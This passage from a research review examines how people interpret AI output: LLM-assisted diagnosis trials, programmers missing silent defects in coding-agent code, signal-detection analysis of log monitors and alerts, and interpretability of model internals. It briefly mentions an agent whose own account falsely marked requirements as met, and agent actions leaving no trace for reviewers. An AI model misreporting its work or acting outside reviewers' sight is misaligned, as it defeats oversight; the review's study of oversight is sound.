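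*From Tool to Teammate*, a response to the Goh trial, changed the tool to a version of GPT-4 with instructions designed for working with doctors on a diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with two ways of working with the AI, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

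*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, which ran in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, including how to write prompts and evaluate answers. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups had taken the training, so this large difference doesn't measure what the training added. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored far lower than their counterparts in the Goh trial, which suggests that they had more room to improve.

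Medical students can also benefit greatly. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model got 77.5% of their top diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

### A correct suggestion already on the screen

Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, published in June 2026, comes closest to isolating how doctors use a model's answer. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, worked through difficult written cases. For each case, those in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, all saw the same suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answer. They did not write prompts, so bad prompts could not have caused their errors. The AI group named the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

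In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues call those 93 cases a failure of uptake. The tool was not at fault in them, but as with the radiologists, whether the doctors made an interpretive error by rejecting the suggestion depends partly on what they knew about the AI's record.

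The first answers from doctors in the AI group may not reflect their best unaided judgement. Before seeing the suggestion, they were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they could revise. If so, some of the 85 corrections replaced hasty guesses that the doctors would have corrected without AI if they had thought longer.

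The trial is also weaker evidence about the danger of wrong suggestions than it seems. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, the risk when GPT-5 was wrong was higher than one in 69.

These trials differ in their cases, scoring and doctors, so they can't show that newer models caused the larger gains. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such research and found that doctors with an AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

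### Repeating the Oxford experiment with newer models

People in the Oxford study used 2024 chatbots, and models have improved greatly since. A newer chatbot might ask better questions or make clearer which condition fits best, but exam scores cannot show whether users would then reach better answers. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice*.

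A larger trial in China has finished collecting data. A copy of its registration on Syfrah (2025) describes 6,360 members of the public who used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine between April and July 2025. Each participant judged one of 48 cases before and after using the tool. The registration gives no results. The trial excludes DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but excludes search engine users only if they finished in under three. That could remove more hasty participants from the DeepSeek group and make the model look more helpful than it was.

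Tests run without human users suggest that newer chatbots still give bad advice about where to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product directed 52% of emergency cases to less urgent care than they needed. In borderline cases, its recommendations often changed, usually towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A user who repeats a relative's reassurance could therefore get worse advice even after describing every symptom. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test can affect how often a model appears to fail.

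*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) uses a design that could show whether better questioning helps real people. Participants used one of three chatbots to prepare for a medical appointment. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same interface. One had minimal instructions, and the other two were instructed to guide the user through a structured preparation, one of them with shorter replies. Because only the instructions differed, the researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to how the chatbot conducted the conversation.

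## Programmers checking the work of a coding agent

A programmer can run code on an example and see whether the result is right, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache can rarely test the answer. People who oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code with little supervision, can therefore produce evidence as well as read it. But they may also misjudge the code because they never ran a revealing test, even if they would have understood its result.

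*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each kind of failure happened. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automated checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

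In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task and visibly failed the checks in another. In the third, it had a silent defect, a seeded error that passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. One of the 72 silent-defect cases had no usable outcome, leaving 71.

### A refund that the code ignored

In the billing task, the function had to add up each gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version also ignored refunds. If a member has an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30, the faulty code gives the right total of $50, so this test does not expose the error even though it checks one of the requirements. If the member instead has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the right total is zero, but the faulty code gives $50.

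Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose the defect. The programmer had to think of testing a refund, or spot the mistake by reading the code. They also had to know what the total should be, since someone who tested a refund without working out the correct total might see $50 and suspect nothing.

### Where the defects got through

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through participants' messages, test runs and edits, much as the Oxford researchers had traced answers through chatbot transcripts.

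| | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

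Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five more cases, they tested a plausible risk that was not the actual defect. They fixed two defects without producing the kind of evidence the researchers were looking for, at least one of them by reading the code.

Participants left 43 defects unfixed. In 34 cases they had no evidence that revealed the defect, in five they had such evidence but did not see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. If they had understood and acted on all the evidence they produced, they would have fixed 37 defects instead of 28. If they had produced revealing evidence for every defect, and handled it as well as they did in the 35 cases where they had it, they would have fixed about 53. The estimate of 53 is probably too high, because people who think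 of the right test may also be better at reading its result.

The counts depend on the researchers' judgements about what each participant was doing. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data, the two agreed 75% of the time. Logs also capture little of what participants read, so some participants recorded as having no revealing evidence may have read the faulty line and thought it was right. They would then have failed to understand the evidence rather than failed to obtain it.

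Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. Dissanayake and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-aimed checks and better interpretation. The evidence is stronger for interpretation, because after allowing for differences between tasks, the rise in recognising defects was statistically significant but the rises in relevant checks and in revealing evidence were not. Everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, which ordinary work may not do.

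A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. The paper's overall rate for silent defects that followed a visible failure, 40%, also implies one more fix than these two groups contain, which matters in groups this small.

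### Is a missing test an interpretive error?

The cases in which the five participants failed to recognise revealing evidence are clear interpretive errors. The cases without such evidence are harder to classify. The agent's code was wrong, so there was a tool error from the start, but the automated checks reported nothing false. A pass meant that the basic functions worked, and they did. A participant who took a pass to mean that the code met every requirement drew a conclusion that the output did not support, as did the home ECG users who took a normal rhythm to mean a healthy heart. One participant described doing this.

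Participants did not always draw that conclusion when they handed in the code. Another participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need more effort. Someone who knows that the checks are limited and stops there anyway has decided how much checking the job is worth, which may be a bad decision but is not a misreading.

The checks were also incomplete. Participants readily noticed defects when a check failed, so adding one refund test would probably have prevented most of the misses in the billing task. An employer can write such a test once and protect every programmer who works on that code. Teaching programmers to test each requirement, however, can catch defects that whoever wrote the checks did not foresee. Where a participant confidently relied on a passing result, both the checks and the participant's interpretation were at fault, and correcting either could have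 been enough to prevent the miss.

How much to expect of the programmer depends on how hard the defect was to find, which varied greatly.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
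| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from additional classes they attended | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one time slot | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

Three-quarters of the people who had the billing defect fixed it, so the others had a reasonable chance of finding it with the same instructions and editor. That argument fails for the conflicts task, where 11 of 12 programmers missed that the code merged a class ending at ten with one starting at ten. For a defect like that, improving the checks looks more promising than blaming the programmers. These rates are rough because each task had only about a dozen cases, and a different set of defects could have given a very different overall result.

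Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Understanding evidence that is already there

Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had revealing evidence. This result may make understanding the evidence seem easier than it is, because someone who thinks of testing a refund may already suspect that the code handles refunds badly. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* by giving every participant the material they needed.

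An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The 86 Python programmers in this experiment saw a function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion written by a language model. They were asked to assume that the function worked and judge whether the assertion was right. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards acceptance.

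The widest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, listing each item once. The faulty assertion kept duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Obtaining evidence and understanding it are hard to separate completely. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion. They were creating a test in their heads to understand code they already had.

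Plain-English comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact comments and raised confidence compared with no comments. Such an incomplete explanation is a tool error that can make an interpretive error more likely.

The 49% figure does not apply directly to test results, because a total of $50 that should be zero is easier to read than a dense logical expression. A programmer can also see that the total is wrong without knowing which line caused it.

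### Confidence was a poor guide

In 34 of the 43 cases where Dissanayake's participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they fixed one, at 4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second.

High confidence was not unreasonable in general, since about 80% of participants' solutions were right, assuming their code for all the other tasks was correct. But their confidence differed little between correct and incorrect solutions, so a manager who ordered a second review only when a programmer felt unsure would have missed most of the defects.

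Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. However, they gave the ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may make people feel thorough. Fixing one also takes time. Neither measure would necessarily give a useful warning before the programmer had found anything.

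A better display can raise people's confidence without helping them find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged the finished work of an agent that answers questions using a web browser. Half of its answers were wrong. The standard display showed the agent's steps and screenshots. A new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence.

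Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the standard one. With only 12 participants, the size of that difference in confidence is very uncertain.

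Some of the extra confidence may have come from a tool error. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it. Repeating the test with an accurate checklist would show whether people still missed the errors and how much of their confidence came from false ticks.

### How developers review agents' work

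Working developers also treat passing tests as proof that code is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. These developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. Many gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait and check the finished code.

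To save time reviewing, some programmers relied on test results instead of reading the code. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or trusted it when they were working with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers. As with the radiologists and their AI, though, agreement is weaker evidence if both are likely to make the same mistake. Some programmers were much stricter, and one approved every line individually. The interviews show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how often they let errors through.

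Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changes to the code and 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

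Reviewers say they apply higher standards to AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written code than for code written by people. When asked what would be enough to approve a change, 55% chose their own reasoning through critical cases for AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Such reasoning would have exposed the billing defect, but only if the reviewer had thought of refunds. The assertion experiment suggests that reviewers should also run the case, because reasoning alone can miss a visible error.

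Reviewers' behavior may differ from what they report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for others. Reviewers could be paying less attention, though cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

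Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them better at finding faults. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Keeping changes simple may therefore help reviewers more than saying who wrote them.

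Even a perfect code review can miss what an agent did while writing the code, because running a command or reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished program. About half of the developers in Wu's survey said they carefully checked most or all of their agents' code, yet 61% of this group often let some type of agent action through without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited logs of agents' actions. Without a log, a reviewer who later suspects a harmful action may have no evidence to examine.

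## Reviewers reading alerts when real faults are rare

An AI agent's log can be too long for anyone to read in full, so a reviewer may see only the entries flagged by a monitor, a program that looks for signs of trouble. A monitor that works exactly as specified can still mislead the reviewer, because how likely an alert is to indicate a real fault depends on how common real faults are. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 entries are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty entries and 5% of the sound ones.

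| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alerts are real, so the chance that an alert marks a real fault is about 8%. A reviewer who knew these figures and still put the chance at 90% would be making an interpretive error, confusing the share of faulty records that the monitor flags with the share of flagged records that are faulty. Doctors sometimes make the same mistake, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). In its example, 1% of screened women have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers but also flag 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of women with a positive result then have cancer, but doctors sometimes put the figure at 80%.

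Dismissing every alert would also be a mistake if faults are serious. An alert raises the chance of a fault about 17-fold, from 0.5% to 8%. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would judge 99.5% of the records correctly, compared with 95% for one who accepted them all, but would miss all 45 faults that the monitor had caught. If a check reliably shows whether there is a fault, checking every alert is worthwhile when missing a fault is more than about 12 times as bad as having to do a check. Like the programmers who knew that their automated checks were limited, a reviewer who knows that an alert means an 8% chance of a fault and decides not to check has not misread the alert.

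Whether the 498 false alerts are tool errors depends on what an alert is supposed to mean. All 498 are errors if an alert means "this record is faulty", but the monitor may be working as intended if it means "this record is worth checking".

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a monitor or a person might make errors. Sensitivity is how well they distinguish signal (here, a fault) from noise, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before reporting a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

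Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate, the share of faulty records flagged, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound records flagged:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who is guessing. The threshold, c, is positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence and negative for someone who needs little. The usual version of the theory assumes that the evidence from faulty and sound records follows two normal curves of equal width. On that assumption, the monitor in the example would perform as follows at other settings, with a weaker monitor shown for comparison.

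| Monitor | Faults caught | False alerts | Alerts that are real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 45 | 498 | 8% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Stricter setting | 35 | 81 | 30% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Laxer setting | 49 | 1,905 | 2.5% | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Weaker monitor | 32 | 1,262 | 2.5% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

A reviewer who saw only the alerts could not tell the lax monitor from the weak one, since 2.5% of the alerts are real in both cases. But the lax monitor only needs a stricter setting, while no setting would make the weak monitor as good as the original. To catch 45 faults, the weak monitor would have to flag about 4,100 fault-free records.

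The same calculation works for reviewers. Suppose one reviewer confirms 10 of the 45 real alerts and 110 of the 498 false ones. That is 22% of each, so this reviewer cannot tell real alerts from false ones and needs training or better evidence. Another reviewer confirms 10 real alerts and only one false one. This reviewer misses just as many faults but has a d′ of about 2, so they could confirm about 40 real alerts, along with roughly 100 false ones, if they were less ready to dismiss alerts. Different instructions might be enough to bring about that change.

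Reviewers' thresholds can change even when their accuracy doesn't. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between people with and without AI help. But people who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme, and their threshold (c) was lower by 0.19 to 0.34. People who got AI help exploring the evidence but no recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, people without AI had a very strict threshold, with c at about 1.2, so whether a lower one was worse depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are.

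AI reviewers can shift the other way, toward rejecting more. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another AI's restaurant recommendations. When the recommendations came with a detailed account of how the AI had verified them, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their d′ did not fall, but they rejected 60% of correct recommendations, up from 39%. There is also a proposal to model the human judges of AI debates in this way, treating each claim as a separate trial.

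### Combining an alarm with one's own observation

Reviewers can usually look at the flagged record as well as the alert. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes an ideal user who combines the two by setting one threshold for cases with an alarm and another for cases without. If missing a fault and raising a false alarm are equally bad in the example, the reviewer should report a fault after an alert only when their own evidence favours one by more than 11 to 1. Without an alert, the threshold is about 1,900 to 1. If missing a fault is 11 times as bad as raising a false alarm, any evidence in favour of a fault is enough after an alert. These figures assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the monitor's, which was not true of the radiologists and their AI.

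*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested how well people do this. Eighty students judged whether products were faulty from the lengths of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an alarm. There were two alarms, one better at the task than the students and one worse. After practice, half of the students continued to receive feedback on each decision. The last column below shows what an ideal user could have achieved, calculated on the assumption that the alarm's mistakes were unrelated to the lengths of the bars.

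| d′ | Alarm alone | Students alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alarm | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Worse alarm | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the better alarm, the ideal user would move their threshold up or down by about 1.2, depending on the signal. Students without feedback moved theirs by 0.8 when the alarm indicated a fault and 0.6 when it did not, so they gave the alarm too little weight. Students with feedback moved theirs by 1.1 and 1.2, which was nearly ideal.

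The results with the worse alarm are more puzzling. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students should have ignored it, but an ideal user could have gained a little from it if its mistakes were independent. Students also did not give it far too much weight on average. They moved their thresholds by 0.2 to 0.6, and the ideal was about 0.5. Instead, they seem to have judged the bars less accurately or less consistently than they had without the alarm, perhaps because they made less effort or grew tired. Telling them to trust the alarm less might not have fixed this. Half of the products were faulty, so the experiment does not show how people combine evidence when faults are rare.

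In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people matched faces more accurately with an algorithm's help, but they were still less accurate on average than the algorithm alone. The doctors who used GPT-4 were also less accurate on average than GPT-4 alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse ten datasets on people who received AI advice. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to take any advice.

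Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's advice and, when a person and the AI disagree, letting a second person who has seen neither answer decide. This would have raised average accuracy by 4.45 percentage points. They attribute the gain largely to people's inability to tell good advice from bad, but the second person was hardly better at picking the right side. These second people agreed with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.5. Most of the gain seems to have come from siding with the AI more often. On these averages, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have done about as well.

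### Base rates people neglect, and base rates nobody tells them

The base rate is the share of cases that are real, and base-rate neglect is giving it too little weight. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when an AI has a distorted base rate too. They told 46 UK residents that in Europe colds were extremely common, flu was common and dengue fever was very rare. Participants read a list of symptoms, chose one of the three diseases, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. They did this 60 times with each of two AIs. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong suggestions from each AI, so both appeared equally accurate.

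Before seeing a suggestion, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers took this as a sign that participants did not neglect dengue's rarity. But they had deliberately picked symptoms that did not point clearly to one disease, so an ideal user who believed the description would hardly ever have chosen dengue. After participants saw the suggestions, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold fell by about a fifth with the balanced AI and rose by more than half with the dengue-heavy AI. Participants using the dengue-heavy AI also became more likely over time to choose dengue before seeing its suggestion.

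When the dengue-heavy AI was right and participants had been wrong, they adopted its answer in only 12% of cases, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. They kept 75% of their right answers when the dengue-heavy AI was wrong, compared with 58% for the balanced AI. This looks like under-reliance on the dengue-heavy AI. However, the experiment's cases did not match the base rates participants had read about, since the balanced set contained the three diseases in equal proportions. Someone who rejected a suggestion of dengue because the disease was so rare could have reasoned well and still been marked wrong. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence of interpretive error.

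Experiments on reading mammograms often include a higher proportion of cancers than radiologists see in their clinics, so that researchers can measure how often readers miss them. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *The message matters* cites evidence that this happens to expert mammogram readers too.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) compared the two settings in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They took 758 mammograms from routine Swedish screening, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists reread them in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates.

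| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to report it. An ideal user would do the same, so many of the extra false alarms may have been reasonable decisions. But a change in threshold cannot explain why d′ was so much lower than in the original screening. The original readers were different people and, unlike the study radiologists, knew about the women's symptoms and earlier biopsies.

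With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also cleared 71 more healthy women. Their d′ rose and their threshold moved towards the AI's, so the additional missed cancers don't mean that the AI had made them worse at reading mammograms. Some of these changes could also have come from reading the images a second time.

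The AI's negative results were also less reliable in the study than they would be in ordinary screening. Of the women it did not flag, 24% had cancer. If 0.5% of screened women had cancer, the same AI would miss cancer in only about one in 600 of the women it did not flag. A radiologist who trusted a negative result as much as in ordinary screening would have relied on it far too much, but could not have known this without knowing the base rate.

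### Judging overridden alerts one by one

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors about doses, allergies and drugs that interact badly, and doctors override many of the warnings. Experts can attribute errors case by case by reviewing the patient's record and judging the alert and the doctor's response separately. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review of 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, carried out by a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse.

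| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert not relevant | 14 (8 wrongly, 6 unclear) | 340 |

Only 7% of the alerts were relevant, close to the 8% in the worked example. Park and colleagues attribute this to fixed rules that ignore the individual patient's condition. The doctors responded appropriately 353 times. Someone who ignored every alert would have been right 354 times, but would have missed 13 relevant alerts that the doctors acted on. The doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the others, which gives a d′ of between 1.7 and 1.9 and a c of about 1. They could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well but were very ready to dismiss both. Reducing the number of irrelevant alerts would address the larger problem and might also make doctors less ready to dismiss the rest.

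The 15 overrides of relevant alerts are the most likely interpretive errors. But the system did not require a response, so we cannot tell from the record whether the doctors misjudged these alerts or never noticed them. The classifications are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the reviewers' initial agreement was 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether responses were appropriate. They settled disagreements by discussion. Park and colleagues also chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the 7% does not describe the whole system.

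Computer logs alone would have been misleading. They showed no override for 182 of the 382 alerts, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor reordered the same prescription within 48 hours.

Override rates are a poor measure of doctors' errors. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Experts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, with a range of 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interactions. Reviewers in these studies agreed much more closely than those in Seoul, with agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97, though their criteria could still be wrong. In all five studies that examined harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events.

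A doctor's stated reason for overriding an alert can help locate the error. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, experts judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care (32%) to be inappropriate. The most common reason doctors gave, for 44% of all the overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. A doctor who gives that reason sincerely has probably understood the alert. If the monitoring never happens, the failure is in the follow-up, and teaching doctors to read alerts better would not fix it.

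## People interpreting a model's internals and its written reasoning

The reviewers in Seoul could check each alert against a patient's record, but researchers studying a language model's internals usually have nothing comparable. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, partly to find aims or knowledge that the model's answers do not reveal. But nobody chose a meaning for the numbers, so there is often no reference standard for interpreting them. If someone draws a false conclusion from a description of a model's internals, it may be impossible to establish that the conclusion is false, let alone whether the error came from the description or the reader.

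### From activations to descriptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, examined an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-9b where the activations for each piece of text form a list of 3,584 numbers. An SAE works in two steps:

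f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations and f is the list of feature strengths. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and for any given input more than 99% of the features are typically off. The second step uses the active features to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W and b so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. This procedure does not require the features to match concepts that the model uses.

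The features also come without names. To interpret one, researchers collect passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics. Because there are too many features for people to inspect, researchers usually have a language model, called an explainer, read the passages and write a description. Another model, the scorer, then tests the description, for example by using it to predict which of several new passages will activate the feature.

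A low score could mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer described it badly or that the scorer made a mistake. Even when none of these problems occurs, a person may read too much into the description.

### High scores for doubtful features

Researchers can create a reference standard by building artificial activations from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the result. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four SAEs reconstructed the activations equally well, accounting for about 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso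 (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery with larger and more realistic artificial data.

Description scores for real language models are not much more reassuring. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random values. The descriptions scored 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the partly random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model itself and found that, in many settings, the scores were similar to those for a trained model.

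Descriptions of features in a random model can be accurate. A feature might respond reliably to a particular word, and a description that names the word would then deserve a high score. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the model had learned the concept or uses it.

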